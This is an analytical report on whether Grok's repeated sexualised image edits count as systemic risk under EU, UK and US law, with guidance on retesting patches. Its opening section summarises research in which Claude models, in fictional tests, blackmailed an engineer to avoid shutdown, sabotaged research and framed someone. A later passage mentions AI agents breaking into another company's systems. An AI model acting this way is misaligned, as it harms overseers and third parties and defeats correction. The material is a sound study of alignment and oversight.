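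Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a fault that Anthropic had found in its own models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time on average across three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a temptation very similar to the one in the test and did not give in. The rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered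 a wider range of situations.

A very different set of examples worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the model never had to resist temptation itself. This "difficult advice" matched the best result on the original tests with about a twenty-eighth as much training text, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the explanations mattered. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate on the original tests was 19 per cent.

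Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can be more effective than only demonstrating the action. Their experiment supports this, but the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, and the researchers admit that they can't fully explain their results. They worked with older Claude models on text, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to an image editor. Their warning about measurement applies more widely. Training a model on cases that resemble a test makes the test less able to detect the fault, so the score can improve even when the model is hardly safer.

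The problem persists in newer models. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also expects that checks based on a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. His team is therefore developing checks that inspect the model's internal activity, but outside testers can't use them without the company's help.

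However, targeted training can remove more than the reported cases. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the faults they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to audits with longer conversations and to larger models. One likely reason is that the agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, so a trick that worked on only one would have scored badly. To check whether a fix carries over in this way, a developer has to use tests it did not train on.

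### How to retest a patch

A retest should include requests that nobody has reported. If the complaints concerned women in bikinis, testers should also try men, other clothing, humiliating poses, other languages and video. Reuters did some of this by including male colleagues. Testers should give the developer the reported cases so that it can protect people quickly. They should keep their own variants secret, because the developer might otherwise train on them and spoil the test.

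Testers also need to try every route to the feature. For Grok, these include the public account, the chatbot inside X, the website, the standalone app and the video tool, each with and without a subscription and from several countries. Other companies may build a model into their products through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Ofcom planned research for summer 2026 on how the APIs of search engines and generative AI services respond to queries that could produce content harmful to children.

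The test result means little without the failure rate before the patch. Once a company has replaced the old version, only the company can run the same requests on both versions, and only if it kept a copy of the old one. Nolan reports that the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve internal documents and data about Grok, but such an order may not guarantee a working copy of the old system. If no copy exists, testers can compare the product with its rivals, as Reuters did, or compare samples of what users made before and after the patch.

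Testers also need to repeat the tests after each update. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were live for only 16 hours, so a product can pass a retest one day and fail the next. Repeating the same requests shows whether the failure rate has changed, and adding new ones helps reveal whether a patch works only on the old requests.

These tests should use adults who have agreed to take part, as the Reuters reporters did. Testers can't check a filter by asking for sexualised images of children, because making such images is a crime in many countries. They can check whether the system will sexualise photographs of consenting adults, but a system that passes this test may still sexualise images of children.

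### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose that every test passes. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability that n tests in a row find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean run 5 per cent of the time comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an assessor who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. At a rate of 1 per cent, 10 million requests of the same kind would produce 100,000 harmful outputs. One failure in the 300 tests would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 per cent.

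To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, testers would need 300,000 tests with no harmful output, and even at that rate, 10 million requests would produce about 100 harmful outputs. Only software could run and judge so many tests. If the software misses one harmful picture in ten, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n, where n is the number of tests, so people should check a sample of its judgements.

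The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the requests people make. Three hundred rewordings of one request are closer to one test than to 300 independent ones. In the Reuters test, some prompts followed others in the same conversation, so an earlier answer could affect a later one. To estimate the rate for ordinary users, testers need a random sample of real requests, which usually only the company has.

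### The argument over patching

Critics often underrate the case for patching one problem at a time. Software developers have long improved their products by fixing faults as users report them and adding a test for each so that it doesn't return. Fixing faults quickly also protects victims. At the rate researcher Genevieve Oh counted in early January, each day of delay meant about 160,000 more sexualised images on X. A crude limit that works today can therefore spare more people than a better model released next month. The Centre for Information Resilience concluded from its study of Grok that even basic safeguards can be effective in stemming abuse.

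Some faults are also as narrow as they look. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly against a specific method of getting past a model's safeguards. Diciu notes that Musk defended Grok by saying "adversarial hacking" sometimes made it do something unexpected, which would be a narrow fault of this kind. But the Reuters reporters did not need to disguise their requests. They told Grok that the person had not consented, and it usually complied.

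The objection to patching is that it treats the known examples as the whole problem. Ajder called the subscriber limit a "blunt instrument" that left the underlying fault in the model. When patches are based on complaints, someone has to suffer and report each new form of the harm before the company acts. Complaints can also fall faster than the harm does, because each patch removes the cases people already know how to recognise.

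Developers can answer much of this objection by patching at once and then testing for a wider fault. If unreported variants fail as rarely as the reported ones across every route and after several updates, the patch probably removed a narrow fault. If the variants still produce harm at close to the old rate, the reported cases were examples of a systematic fault, however quickly the company fixed them.

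## Applying the European tests of systemic risk

EU law contains two tests of systemic risk. The DSA deals with how very large platforms handle risks to society, while the AI Act deals with risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Grok's images fit the DSA's test well but the AI Act's poorly. Neither test depends on whether a fault is systematic in the engineers' sense. Evidence about shared causes, rates and failed patches still matters under both laws, mostly for judging whether a company assessed a risk properly and did enough to reduce it.

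### What platforms must assess

Under older EU law, a platform was generally not liable for illegal content if it removed the content promptly after someone reported it. MediaLaws' *The Commission Moves on Grok* explains that the DSA keeps much of that regime and adds a duty to examine how the platform's own design may cause or spread harm. This duty, in Articles 34 and 35, applies only to platforms and search engines above the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which the Commission and national regulators work together, lists 23 such platforms, including X, and two search engines in its latest annual report. A small "nudify" website therefore has no duty to assess systemic risks, however much harm it does per user.

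Article 34 of the DSA requires the companies on the list to identify, analyse and assess their systemic risks every year. Every assessment must cover four categories of risk, which the DSA sets out in place of a single definition of "systemic risk".

| Category in Article 34(1) | What it covers | How it applies to Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Illegal content | The spread of anything that breaks EU or national law, such as child sexual abuse material | Sexualised images of children, and images of adults where the law forbids them |
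| (b) Fundamental rights | Actual or foreseeable harm to rights such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child | Altered photographs of people who did not agree |
| (c) Public life | Harm to civic debate, elections or public security | Weak, without evidence that the images drove people out of public life |
| (d) Violence and well-being | Harm related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, or physical and mental well-being | Strong, since most of the reported victims were women and girls |

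In its Grok investigation, the European Commission names the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to physical and mental well-being. The DSA leaves it to other laws to decide what is illegal, and national laws differ. In January, X promised to block pictures of real people in revealing clothes where such pictures are illegal, which addresses at most the first of these risks. X also has to assess the risk to well-being, because a humiliating picture can harm someone in a country that has not banned it.

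Article 34 covers risks that stem from a service's design, how it functions or how people use it, including deliberate misuse. Recital 80, part of the introductory text that explains the law's aims, gives misuse of a service for criminal offences as an example. Musk's comparison of Grok to a pen may be relevant to the guilt of the person who typed the request, but it does not exempt X from assessing what people would type.

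In its 2024 report, X put a lot of weight on users when it defined systemic risk. It described itself as one of many platforms that people misuse and warned that "bad actors may stay a step ahead". Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, argues that this wording shifts responsibility from the company to its users. X also mentioned design and functioning, and it was right that some abusers will always get through. But in January 2026 people didn't need to stay a step ahead of Grok's safeguards, because a plain request was often enough.

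### Weighing severity and probability

For each risk, a company has to consider how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The DSA sets no common scale, and Watolla found that social media companies had each invented their own. X rates severity on five levels, dividing it into scope, scale and remediability (how far the harm can be put right), and rates probability on four. Snapchat uses three levels for each, and Google uses no numbered scale.

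Companies also rate each risk twice, once as it would be without safeguards (inherent risk) and once with them (residual risk). Meta rated the inherent risk of child abuse material on Facebook as tier 5 and the residual risk as tier 2. The gap between the ratings is the company's estimate of how well its safeguards work, which outsiders can check by retesting the safeguards.

X's description of the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" seems to refer to the residual risk, meaning what remains after controls, because the same report says that "the controls for this risk are assessed to be managed". The rating therefore depended on those controls working. Vergnolle found that X's annual reports left out Grok, so they can't have shown that X had controls for what the chatbot might produce.

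X could have applied its own method to Grok's picture editor. The scope was wide, since anyone with a photograph online could become a target. Remediability was poor because strangers could save the results. On probability, MediaLaws points out that sexual deepfakes were already a well-documented use of generative AI. The inherent risk was high, and only strong, tested safeguards could have justified a low rating for residual risk.

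An annual report may come too late for a new feature, so companies must also carry out an "ad hoc" assessment before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on the platform's risks, and send it to the Commission. The law doesn't define how large an impact has to be to count as "critical". Altering a stranger's photograph in a public reply is a different activity from making a picture of an invented person, and it creates a victim who never used the tool. That difference would weaken any argument from X that the editor only extended image tools it had offered since 2024.

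Article 35 then requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has identified. The company must consider how those measures would affect fundamental rights, especially freedom of expression. It doesn't have to eliminate every risk. A filter that blocked all photographs of women in swimwear would stop many of Grok's abusive images, but it would also block holiday pictures and sports reporting, so X could reasonably look for something narrower.

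### Why the Commission need not count incidents

A platform breaches Articles 34 and 35 if it assesses or mitigates systemic risks inadequately. The harmful images are evidence of a breach but do not themselves constitute one. The Board distinguishes the risk of harm from actual harm, and notes that a platform has a duty to reduce a systemic risk as soon as that risk exists. MediaLaws likewise argues that the decisive question is whether X could foresee the risks and dealt with them before launching Grok widely, rather than whether it could have avoided every harmful output.

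Two hypothetical platforms show the difference. One launches an image editor without any risk assessment, and has already broken the law when the Commission finds out, although nobody has yet abused the editor. The other tests its editor thoroughly, installs a good filter and sends the Commission a candid report, but a group of skilled users finds an elaborate way around the filter and makes 500 harmful pictures. If this second platform responds quickly, it may have complied throughout.

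The Commission has already fined the online marketplace Temu 200 million euros over a weak assessment, according to Sarah K (2026) in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*. Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce and had not examined its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. Sarah K writes for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for strict enforcement, but this part of the account only summarizes the Commission's findings. The European Commission also reports preliminary findings that Meta did not properly assess the severity and probability of scam advertisements.

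X's omission of Grok from its reports looks worse than Temu's description of a risk in general terms. But Temu's fault was in assessing its core business, whereas X might argue that its reports did not need to cover Grok.

Incident counts remain useful in three parts of such a case. Early incidents can show that a company should have foreseen the later ones. The rate of harm after a patch helps show whether the mitigation was effective, and the total number of incidents affects the gravity of the breach and therefore the fine. A systemic risk also requires some scale. As Hacker and colleagues read Recital 80, illegal content becomes a systemic risk only when the platform can spread or amplify it, which would exclude one picture that a user makes and deletes in private. A feature that could publish such pictures to millions of people would qualify even before it published any.

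### The Commission's investigation of Grok

On 19 September 2025 the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about Grok's antisemitic posts of that summer, according to the longer version of its announcement that IT-Online published. X therefore knew three months before the surge in sexualised images that the regulator regarded Grok as part of the platform's risks. That doesn't prove that X foresaw those images, but it makes the absence of Grok from X's reports harder to excuse.

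When X announced its restrictions on 14 January 2026, a Commission spokesperson said that if they proved ineffective it would use the DSA's "full enforcement toolbox", according to Reuters' *EU will carefully assess X’s promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says* (2026). The Commission opened its formal investigation twelve days later. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) lists the provisions X may have breached:

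- Article 34(1) and (2), if X did not properly assess the systemic risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform.
- Article 35(1), if X did not take adequate measures against those risks.
- Article 42(2), if X did not send the Commission the reports it owed, including one on Grok.

On the same day, the Commission widened its December 2023 investigation into X's recommender systems, which choose the posts each user sees. The investigation now also covers X's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok. If Grok both makes pictures and helps decide who sees them, a fault in one function could increase the harm from the other. So far this is a concern about design, and the counts of Grok's images don't measure how much the recommender helped spread them.

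A senior Commission official welcomed X's January changes but said they did not resolve all the systemic risks. The official also said there were grounds to believe that X had made no ad hoc assessment when it introduced Grok's functions in Europe (Jones, 2026, *EU opens probe into Musk's Grok chatbot*). This allegation is the simplest to check, because X either has a report that predates the launch or doesn't. Whether X's safeguards are adequate is harder to judge, and that judgment will depend on retests like those Reuters and others carried out.

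The Commission said it would gather evidence through further requests, interviews or inspections. It could also impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service", according to Gazette.ie's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Commission had issued preliminary findings, which set out its case so that the company can reply. The Commission took two years to fine X in an earlier case, so this delay is not unusual.

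### X's position and Vergnolle's study

When asked about the investigation, X referred to its statement of 14 January, but it has better arguments. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen sharply by mid-January, which suggests that X took the problem seriously once it was public. X could also say that no report written before December 2025 could have described a surge that had not yet happened.

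The speed of the response is relevant to Article 35 and might reduce a fine, but it can't replace an assessment that X was required to do before launch. The timing of the surge doesn't explain the omission either, because Article 34 covers foreseeable harm and Grok had been generating images on X since 2024.

X's strongest argument may be that its DSA duties apply to it as a platform, while Grok also exists as a separate chatbot with its own website and app. A company that runs several services doesn't have to include all of them in the risk report for one. Vergnolle examined company law and the technical links between the services, and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concluded that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or a "related system", the DSA's term for a system whose design or functioning can create risks for the platform.

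That conclusion is convincing for the public account, which takes requests on X and publishes its answers there. It is less convincing for pictures that people make in the standalone app and never post. If people do post them, X has to deal with their spread, but it could argue that the app's own safeguards fall outside its duties as a platform. Vergnolle wants the Commission to define a related system so that platforms can't choose to leave out integrated services. A narrow definition would leave a large gap, given how easily users moved from Grok's account to the app after the January restrictions.

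She also found that X's reports addressed the protection of minors mainly through age checks and controls on minors' access to the platform. Age checks can keep a child away from harmful content, but they don't protect a child whose photograph an adult has uploaded. X could have carried out every measure in that part of its reports and still missed the risk that Grok created.

X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the DSA fine it received in December 2025, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support it, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). A finding against X over Grok could therefore take years to become final.

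### The AI Act's definition

Unlike the DSA, the AI Act defines systemic risk. The definition, in Article 3(65), covers risks from general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. It has three elements, all of which must be present.

| Element | What it means | How it applies to Grok's images |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities" | It comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models | Doubtful, because much less advanced models can also undress people in photographs |
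| It has a significant impact on the EU market | The impact comes from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society | Probable if the "market" includes people's rights, but harder to show if it means only commerce |
| It can spread at scale across the value chain | The harm can pass from the model into the products and services that companies build on it | Possible, though Grok's images spread mostly from user to user |

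Hacker and colleagues prefer the broader meaning of "market". They argue that the AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights, and that the EU's market is a legal creation that includes those rights. They admit that the wording isn't conclusive. If a court adopted the commercial meaning, even very widespread discrimination might not qualify as a systemic risk unless someone could show its economic effects.

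The third element also describes a different kind of spread from the one that matters under the DSA. Hacker and colleagues call spread under the AI Act vertical, because it runs from a model into other companies' products, and spread under the DSA horizontal, because it runs among the users of a platform. A faulty model that 500 companies have built into their recruitment software is a clear example of vertical spread. When Grok's account publishes pictures to X's users, the spread is horizontal, although xAI's model could also spread harm vertically if other companies used it to edit images.

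The definition must be read with Article 51, which determines which models carry the extra duties. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model on other grounds. Hacker and colleagues argue that high capability should not be enough for the systemic-risk label, since a very capable model might have near-perfect safeguards. Even when a model has the label, its provider must treat a particular harm as a systemic risk only if that harm meets the definition.

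### Harms that older models can also cause

The word "specific" in the first element causes the most difficulty. "Nudify" tools existed long before Grok and ran on models that were far from the most advanced. Whether Grok's images can count as a systemic risk under the AI Act depends on what has to be specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues set out three readings.

One reading is that the whole category of harm must be new. There is good reason to reject it, because it would leave very little of the definition. It would exclude sexual deepfakes, which older models could make, but also cyberattacks and disinformation, which older models could assist with.

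Regulators could also compare levels of risk. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a risk could be specific to advanced models if it is much higher for them. If an older model gives a would-be bioterrorist almost no useful help and a new one gives a great deal, the increase makes the risk systemic. If an older image editor digitally undresses people in 70 of 100 attempts and a new one in 75, with equally realistic results, the risk is about the same. It would fall outside the definition even if both tools were hurting thousands of people.

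Under the broadest reading, the risk only has to come from an ability that advanced models have, even if less advanced models have it too. Image generation would then be enough, so the risk from Grok's images could qualify as systemic.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer this broader meaning, but conclude that the comparison of risk levels fits the text better. Recital 110 describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to computing power and advanced results on benchmarks, which would make little sense if ordinary image generation counted as such a capability. The AI Office also assumes in its guidelines that only the most advanced models have these capabilities.

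The Commission could still try to show that Grok increased the level of risk. A recent model may produce more convincing pictures from a shorter request, and an assessor could measure this by giving the same requests to Grok and to an older editor. But the comparison would need to separate the model's abilities from the platform's features, because much of Grok's additional harm came from publication on X. ChatGPT and Gemini were advanced models, yet they refused the requests that Reuters put to Grok in January. This suggests that missing safeguards contributed more to the risk than advanced capability did.

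If the definition is read as a comparison, a harmful ability that spreads from the newest models to cheap ones may no longer count as systemic, because it is no longer specific to the frontier, even though more people can misuse it. A model can also lose its systemic-risk status when a competitor releases a better one, even though its own risks haven't changed. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem".

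There are sensible reasons to place the heaviest duties on a few advanced models. With a clear threshold, companies know whether the duties apply to them, small developers avoid the cost, and a regulator with limited staff can concentrate on the most likely sources of trouble. Hacker and colleagues accept those reasons but object that the law treats a choice about whom to regulate as a fact about where systemic risk comes from. They would define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models and separately list the models that carry extra duties.

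### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives model providers more practical guidance. It specifies four systemic risks, which Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, explain in plain terms:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks arise if a model makes it easier to carry out an attack with such weapons or to cause an accident.
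- Cyber offence means enabling large or sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical ones.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Harmful manipulation means enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people making high-stakes decisions.

Sexualised pictures of private individuals don't fit any of the Code's four categories of systemic risk. The incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems are much closer to cyber offence and loss of control, though a single break-in does not necessarily reach the level the Code describes. The AI Act's test therefore suits the agent cases better than Grok's images, even though the images hurt far more people.

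The list was a compromise. Hacker and colleagues describe a dispute during the drafting between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme dangers and others who wanted equal attention to harms such as discrimination. Those harms were already affecting vulnerable people, but including them would make providers' costs harder to predict. The Code requires providers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks beyond the four. It also mentions features that fit Grok's images well, including high speed, difficulty of reversal and uneven effects on different groups. A provider could therefore add sexual deepfakes to its own list. But the risk would still have to be specific to high-impact capabilities, and a provider has little reason to volunteer for the extra work.

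The images can be unlawful even if they fall outside the definition of systemic risk. The AI Act has separately prohibited AI-generated sexual content made without consent since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### Models built into large platforms

The DSA and the AI Act can both apply when a company puts a general-purpose model into a very large platform, as X did with Grok. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent duplicate work. Because the platform already has to manage its risks under the DSA, the corresponding duties of the AI Act "should be presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption ends if significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and are identified in the model.

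Suppose a platform adds a chatbot that might spread election falsehoods and might also help users plan a cyberattack. The DSA covers the falsehoods, so the platform's risk assessment should address them. A cyberattack could damage systems outside the platform, such as a hospital's or a bank's, so that risk might need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The presumption saves effort only if the platform's DSA assessment covers the model, and X's did not. If xAI had relied on the presumption, the paperwork under each law could have referred to the other law without anyone assessing the chatbot. A regulator could reasonably refuse to apply the presumption in such a case, but Recital 118 doesn't make it conditional on a good DSA report. Recitals also guide how a law is interpreted but don't create duties.

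Hacker and colleagues propose a joint assessment with three parts. The platform would examine how the model changes the platform's existing risks, the model's provider would examine how the platform changes the model's risks, and both would look for risks that appear only in combination. Grok's case belongs in the third part. Testing the model alone could have shown that it would undress people in pictures, and studying X alone could have shown how quickly posts spread. Foreseeing that strangers would request such pictures in replies to the victim's own posts required considering the two together.

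### How the Board identifies recurrent risks

Article 35 also requires the Board to publish a yearly report on the "most prominent and recurrent" systemic risks. For its second report, dated 1 July 2026, the Board read the platforms' own risk assessments and audits, along with evidence from researchers, civil society groups and national authorities. It included risks that platforms had reported, and risks they had missed if several independent experts supported including them. The Board doesn't count incidents, and its account of this method sets no minimum number of incidents, platforms or countries, so the report doesn't establish when repeated incidents become systemic.

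"Recurrent" here describes a type of risk that keeps appearing across these sources, not a particular fault that returned after a company said it had fixed it. A risk that every platform mentions each year would qualify even if all of them controlled it well. A harm could recur every week on one platform and still get little attention from the Board if few others noticed it.

The second report covers February 2025 to February 2026, which includes the Grok surge. The Board notes that AI-generated sexual deepfakes, mostly of women and minors, had spread widely on some very large platforms. It also passes on warnings from civil society groups about photographs altered to make people appear unclothed. These passages support the view that such images are a known type of systemic risk. They can't establish that X broke the law, because the Board states that no part of the report assesses any company's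 compliance.

Watolla argues that the Board's first report, published on 18 November 2025, mostly summarised what platforms and civil society groups had written. Readers couldn't tell which source supported which statement, and the chapter on risks followed the DSA's four categories in order, without examining which risks were more common or how they varied between countries. The Board also listed safeguards without judging whether they worked, although Article 35 calls for best practices.

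Most of this criticism is fair, and it matters for repeated misuse. For example, if the Board had compared the platforms' rating scales, it could have asked why X rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk and on what evidence. In the second report, the Board still declines to call any safeguard a good practice, though it now groups some by type of service and promises to identify best practices in future editions.

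One of Watolla's criticisms seems to rest on a misreading. She writes that the Board limited its first report to risks that had already materialised, but the sentence she quotes, that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", means nearly the opposite. The Board described possible harms without addressing whether they had occurred, so readers can't learn from the report which of the risks are already hurting people.

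### Whether the concept is too vague

Critics of the DSA argue that a company can't reliably predict what will count as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues review this literature. Some scholars object that an open list without a core definition invites political pressure and bargaining between platforms and regulators. Others point out that it may be unclear which system a company should assess. Experts from different disciplines can also study the same platform and reach incompatible conclusions, with no agreed way to choose between them. Palumbo raises a constitutional concern about how much political discretion such a loose concept gives regulators. Financial regulators also work with systemic risk, but they have clearer mandates and sets of indicators.

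These objections are stronger because the fines can be so large. A company should be able to find out what the law requires before a regulator punishes it. The vagueness can also help a careless company, which may describe its risks so broadly that nobody can show it left one out.

An open list can cover harms from new products that lawmakers didn't foresee. When the EU adopted the DSA in 2022, few people would have thought to list a chatbot that edits strangers' photographs in public replies, but the DSA's four categories cover it. The Code of Practice is more predictable because it names its four main risks, but this also leaves a provider to decide whether Grok's images pose a systemic risk.

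X has a weak defence if it argues that the rules are too vague. Article 34 names both illegal content and gender-based violence, and Recital 80 gives child sexual abuse material as an example, so X didn't need a precise theory of systemic risk to know that a tool for altering photographs required an assessment. The rules are less clear about whether an app outside the platform is a related system, when a new feature has a "critical" impact, and how much testing is enough. A company that seriously tried to answer those questions and got one wrong would deserve more leniency than one that never considered them.

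The Commission could make the law more predictable without closing the list. It can already issue guidelines on reducing particular risks, and it could publish a common scale for severity and probability, with worked examples of features that need an assessment before launch. A closed list would not settle how to measure the risks on it. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on the Code's four risks, using 19 public benchmarks, and found that safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points when they counted each model's worst response to each test item instead of its average. Two assessors who agreed on which risks were systemic could therefore still disagree about whether a model was safe enough.

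## Applying British duties and American defect and consumer law

British and American law can deal with repeated harm without a concept of systemic risk. The UK's Online Safety Act covers how a company assesses and manages the risks of its service. American vehicle safety law counts failures, product liability law compares a product with a safer design, and consumer law looks at what a company told its customers and how it exposed them to injury. Evidence that is enough under one of these laws may prove little under another.

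### What the Online Safety Act requires

The *Online Safety Act 2023* covers search engines and services on which users can share content with one another. Its duties on illegal content apply to every user-to-user service in scope, whereas the DSA reserves its systemic-risk duties for the largest platforms. A provider's size and capacity help determine which measures are proportionate, so small providers get some relief.

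Under section 9, a provider must carry out a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content, and another before "any significant change" to the service's design or operation. It must consider how easily and quickly content can spread, which functions raise the risk and how the business model affects it. It must also separately assess each kind of "priority" illegal content, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent.

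The assessment duty took effect in March 2025, nine months before the surge in Grok's images, and would apply to any picture-editing function X added after that date. The threshold for a new assessment also looks lower than under the DSA, which requires one only for functions likely to have a critical impact on a platform's risks.

Section 10 requires the provider to take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering priority illegal content and to reduce the risk that people use the service to commit priority offences. The provider must also run systems and processes designed to limit how long such content stays up, and to take illegal content down swiftly once the provider knows of it. These duties extend to the design of features, rules on who can use them, moderation and staffing.

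Ofcom judges a platform's system rather than individual posts. The OSA Network quotes Lord Parkinson, the minister who took the bill through the House of Lords, as saying in July 2023 that Ofcom would not penalise platforms for "making the wrong calls" on individual items. Even a good moderation team will miss some posts among millions. If Ofcom fined them for each miss, platforms would have a strong reason to delete anything doubtful, including lawful speech.

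A single post can still be useful evidence. If a picture stays up for a week after ten people report it, Ofcom can ask whether anybody read the reports. A hundred such pictures would point to a problem with staffing or design, since one moderator's mistake would be unlikely to explain them all.

A company might respond to this kind of law by writing impressive procedures while its service continues to cause harm. The Act helps prevent this by requiring a provider's measures to "effectively mitigate and manage" the risks it has identified. However, the measures need only be proportionate, so Ofcom also has to work out what a company of X's size could reasonably have done.

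### Ofcom's investigation of X

Ofcom contacted X about Grok's images on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation. It set out to examine whether X had:

- assessed the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, including before significant changes to the service;
- taken appropriate steps to prevent them from seeing priority illegal content;
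- taken illegal content down swiftly once it knew of it;
- had regard to protecting users from breaches of privacy law;
- assessed the risks to children in the UK, again including before significant changes;
- used highly effective age checks to keep children from seeing pornography.

None of these questions depends on who typed the request. On 3 January, X promised to suspend users who ask for illegal images. That promise is relevant only as one of X's safeguards, and Ofcom can ask how well it worked. Ofcom has since carried out its behavioural audit of Grok on X and, in October, narrowed the case to illegal content.

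The number of images can influence how Ofcom responds, but it does not determine whether X broke these duties. The law firm Bristows' guide *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act* lists the severity and scale of the harm among the factors Ofcom weighs in choosing its approach. Ofcom also considers whether an apparent breach was deliberate and how strong the evidence is. It can order a company to change its service and fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

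The Act covers only what people in the UK can see. Ofcom notes that platforms can protect them without hiding the content from users elsewhere. X could therefore comply with British law while people in other countries can still see a fake picture of a woman in Leeds.

### Chatbots outside the Act

Ofcom also considered investigating xAI, which provides Grok as a standalone chatbot. On 3 February, Ofcom announced that it could not investigate the standalone chatbot's creation of illegal images in this case. Digital Policy Alert records this as a finding that xAI is outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. That overstates the announcement, because Ofcom was still deciding whether to investigate xAI under the Act's separate rules on age checks for services that publish pornography.

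According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), the Act leaves out a chatbot altogether if it meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search multiple websites or databases when it answers;
- it cannot generate pornographic content.

Even if a chatbot fails one of these conditions, the Act may not cover everything it does. When a chatbot makes a picture without searching the internet, the Act generally applies only if the picture is pornographic or users can share it with one another through the service. Ofcom's powers over identical pictures from the same model could therefore depend on whether Grok's account posted them on X or a user made them privately in the app.

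The pornography rules don't fill this gap, because they protect viewers, not the people pictured. Ofcom has fined a "nudify" site, but only for lacking robust age checks.

Other British laws still apply. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how they developed and deployed Grok and whether they had safeguards against harmful images made from people's personal data. Since 6 February it has also been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one.

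Parliament has given ministers the power to close the gap in the Online Safety Act, but they have not yet used it. In April 2026 a minister told the House of Commons that the government wanted to "remove any ambiguity over whether services like Grok are subject" to the rules on illegal content (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act then added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains that this power applies to any internet service capable of producing AI-generated content, so it could bring far more chatbots under the Act.

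DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation from 8 December 2026 to 26 January 2027 on how to use the power. The department, which is responsible for digital policy, plans to put regulations before Parliament in 2027. Providers would then have to consider how likely their service is to create illegal material and reduce that likelihood, even if nobody shares that material.

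### How many failures make a defect

The clearest test of when repeated failures amount to a defect comes from a dispute under American vehicle safety law. In the 1960s General Motors (GM) fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a three-piece wheel that sometimes failed suddenly. The government wanted GM to notify the owners of a defect, but GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks, often with heavy campers.

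In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, held that a vehicle or component is defective if it is "subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation". The court rejected both the trial court's holding that a large number of failures was a defect whatever the cause and GM's argument that only failures within its stated weight limits should count.

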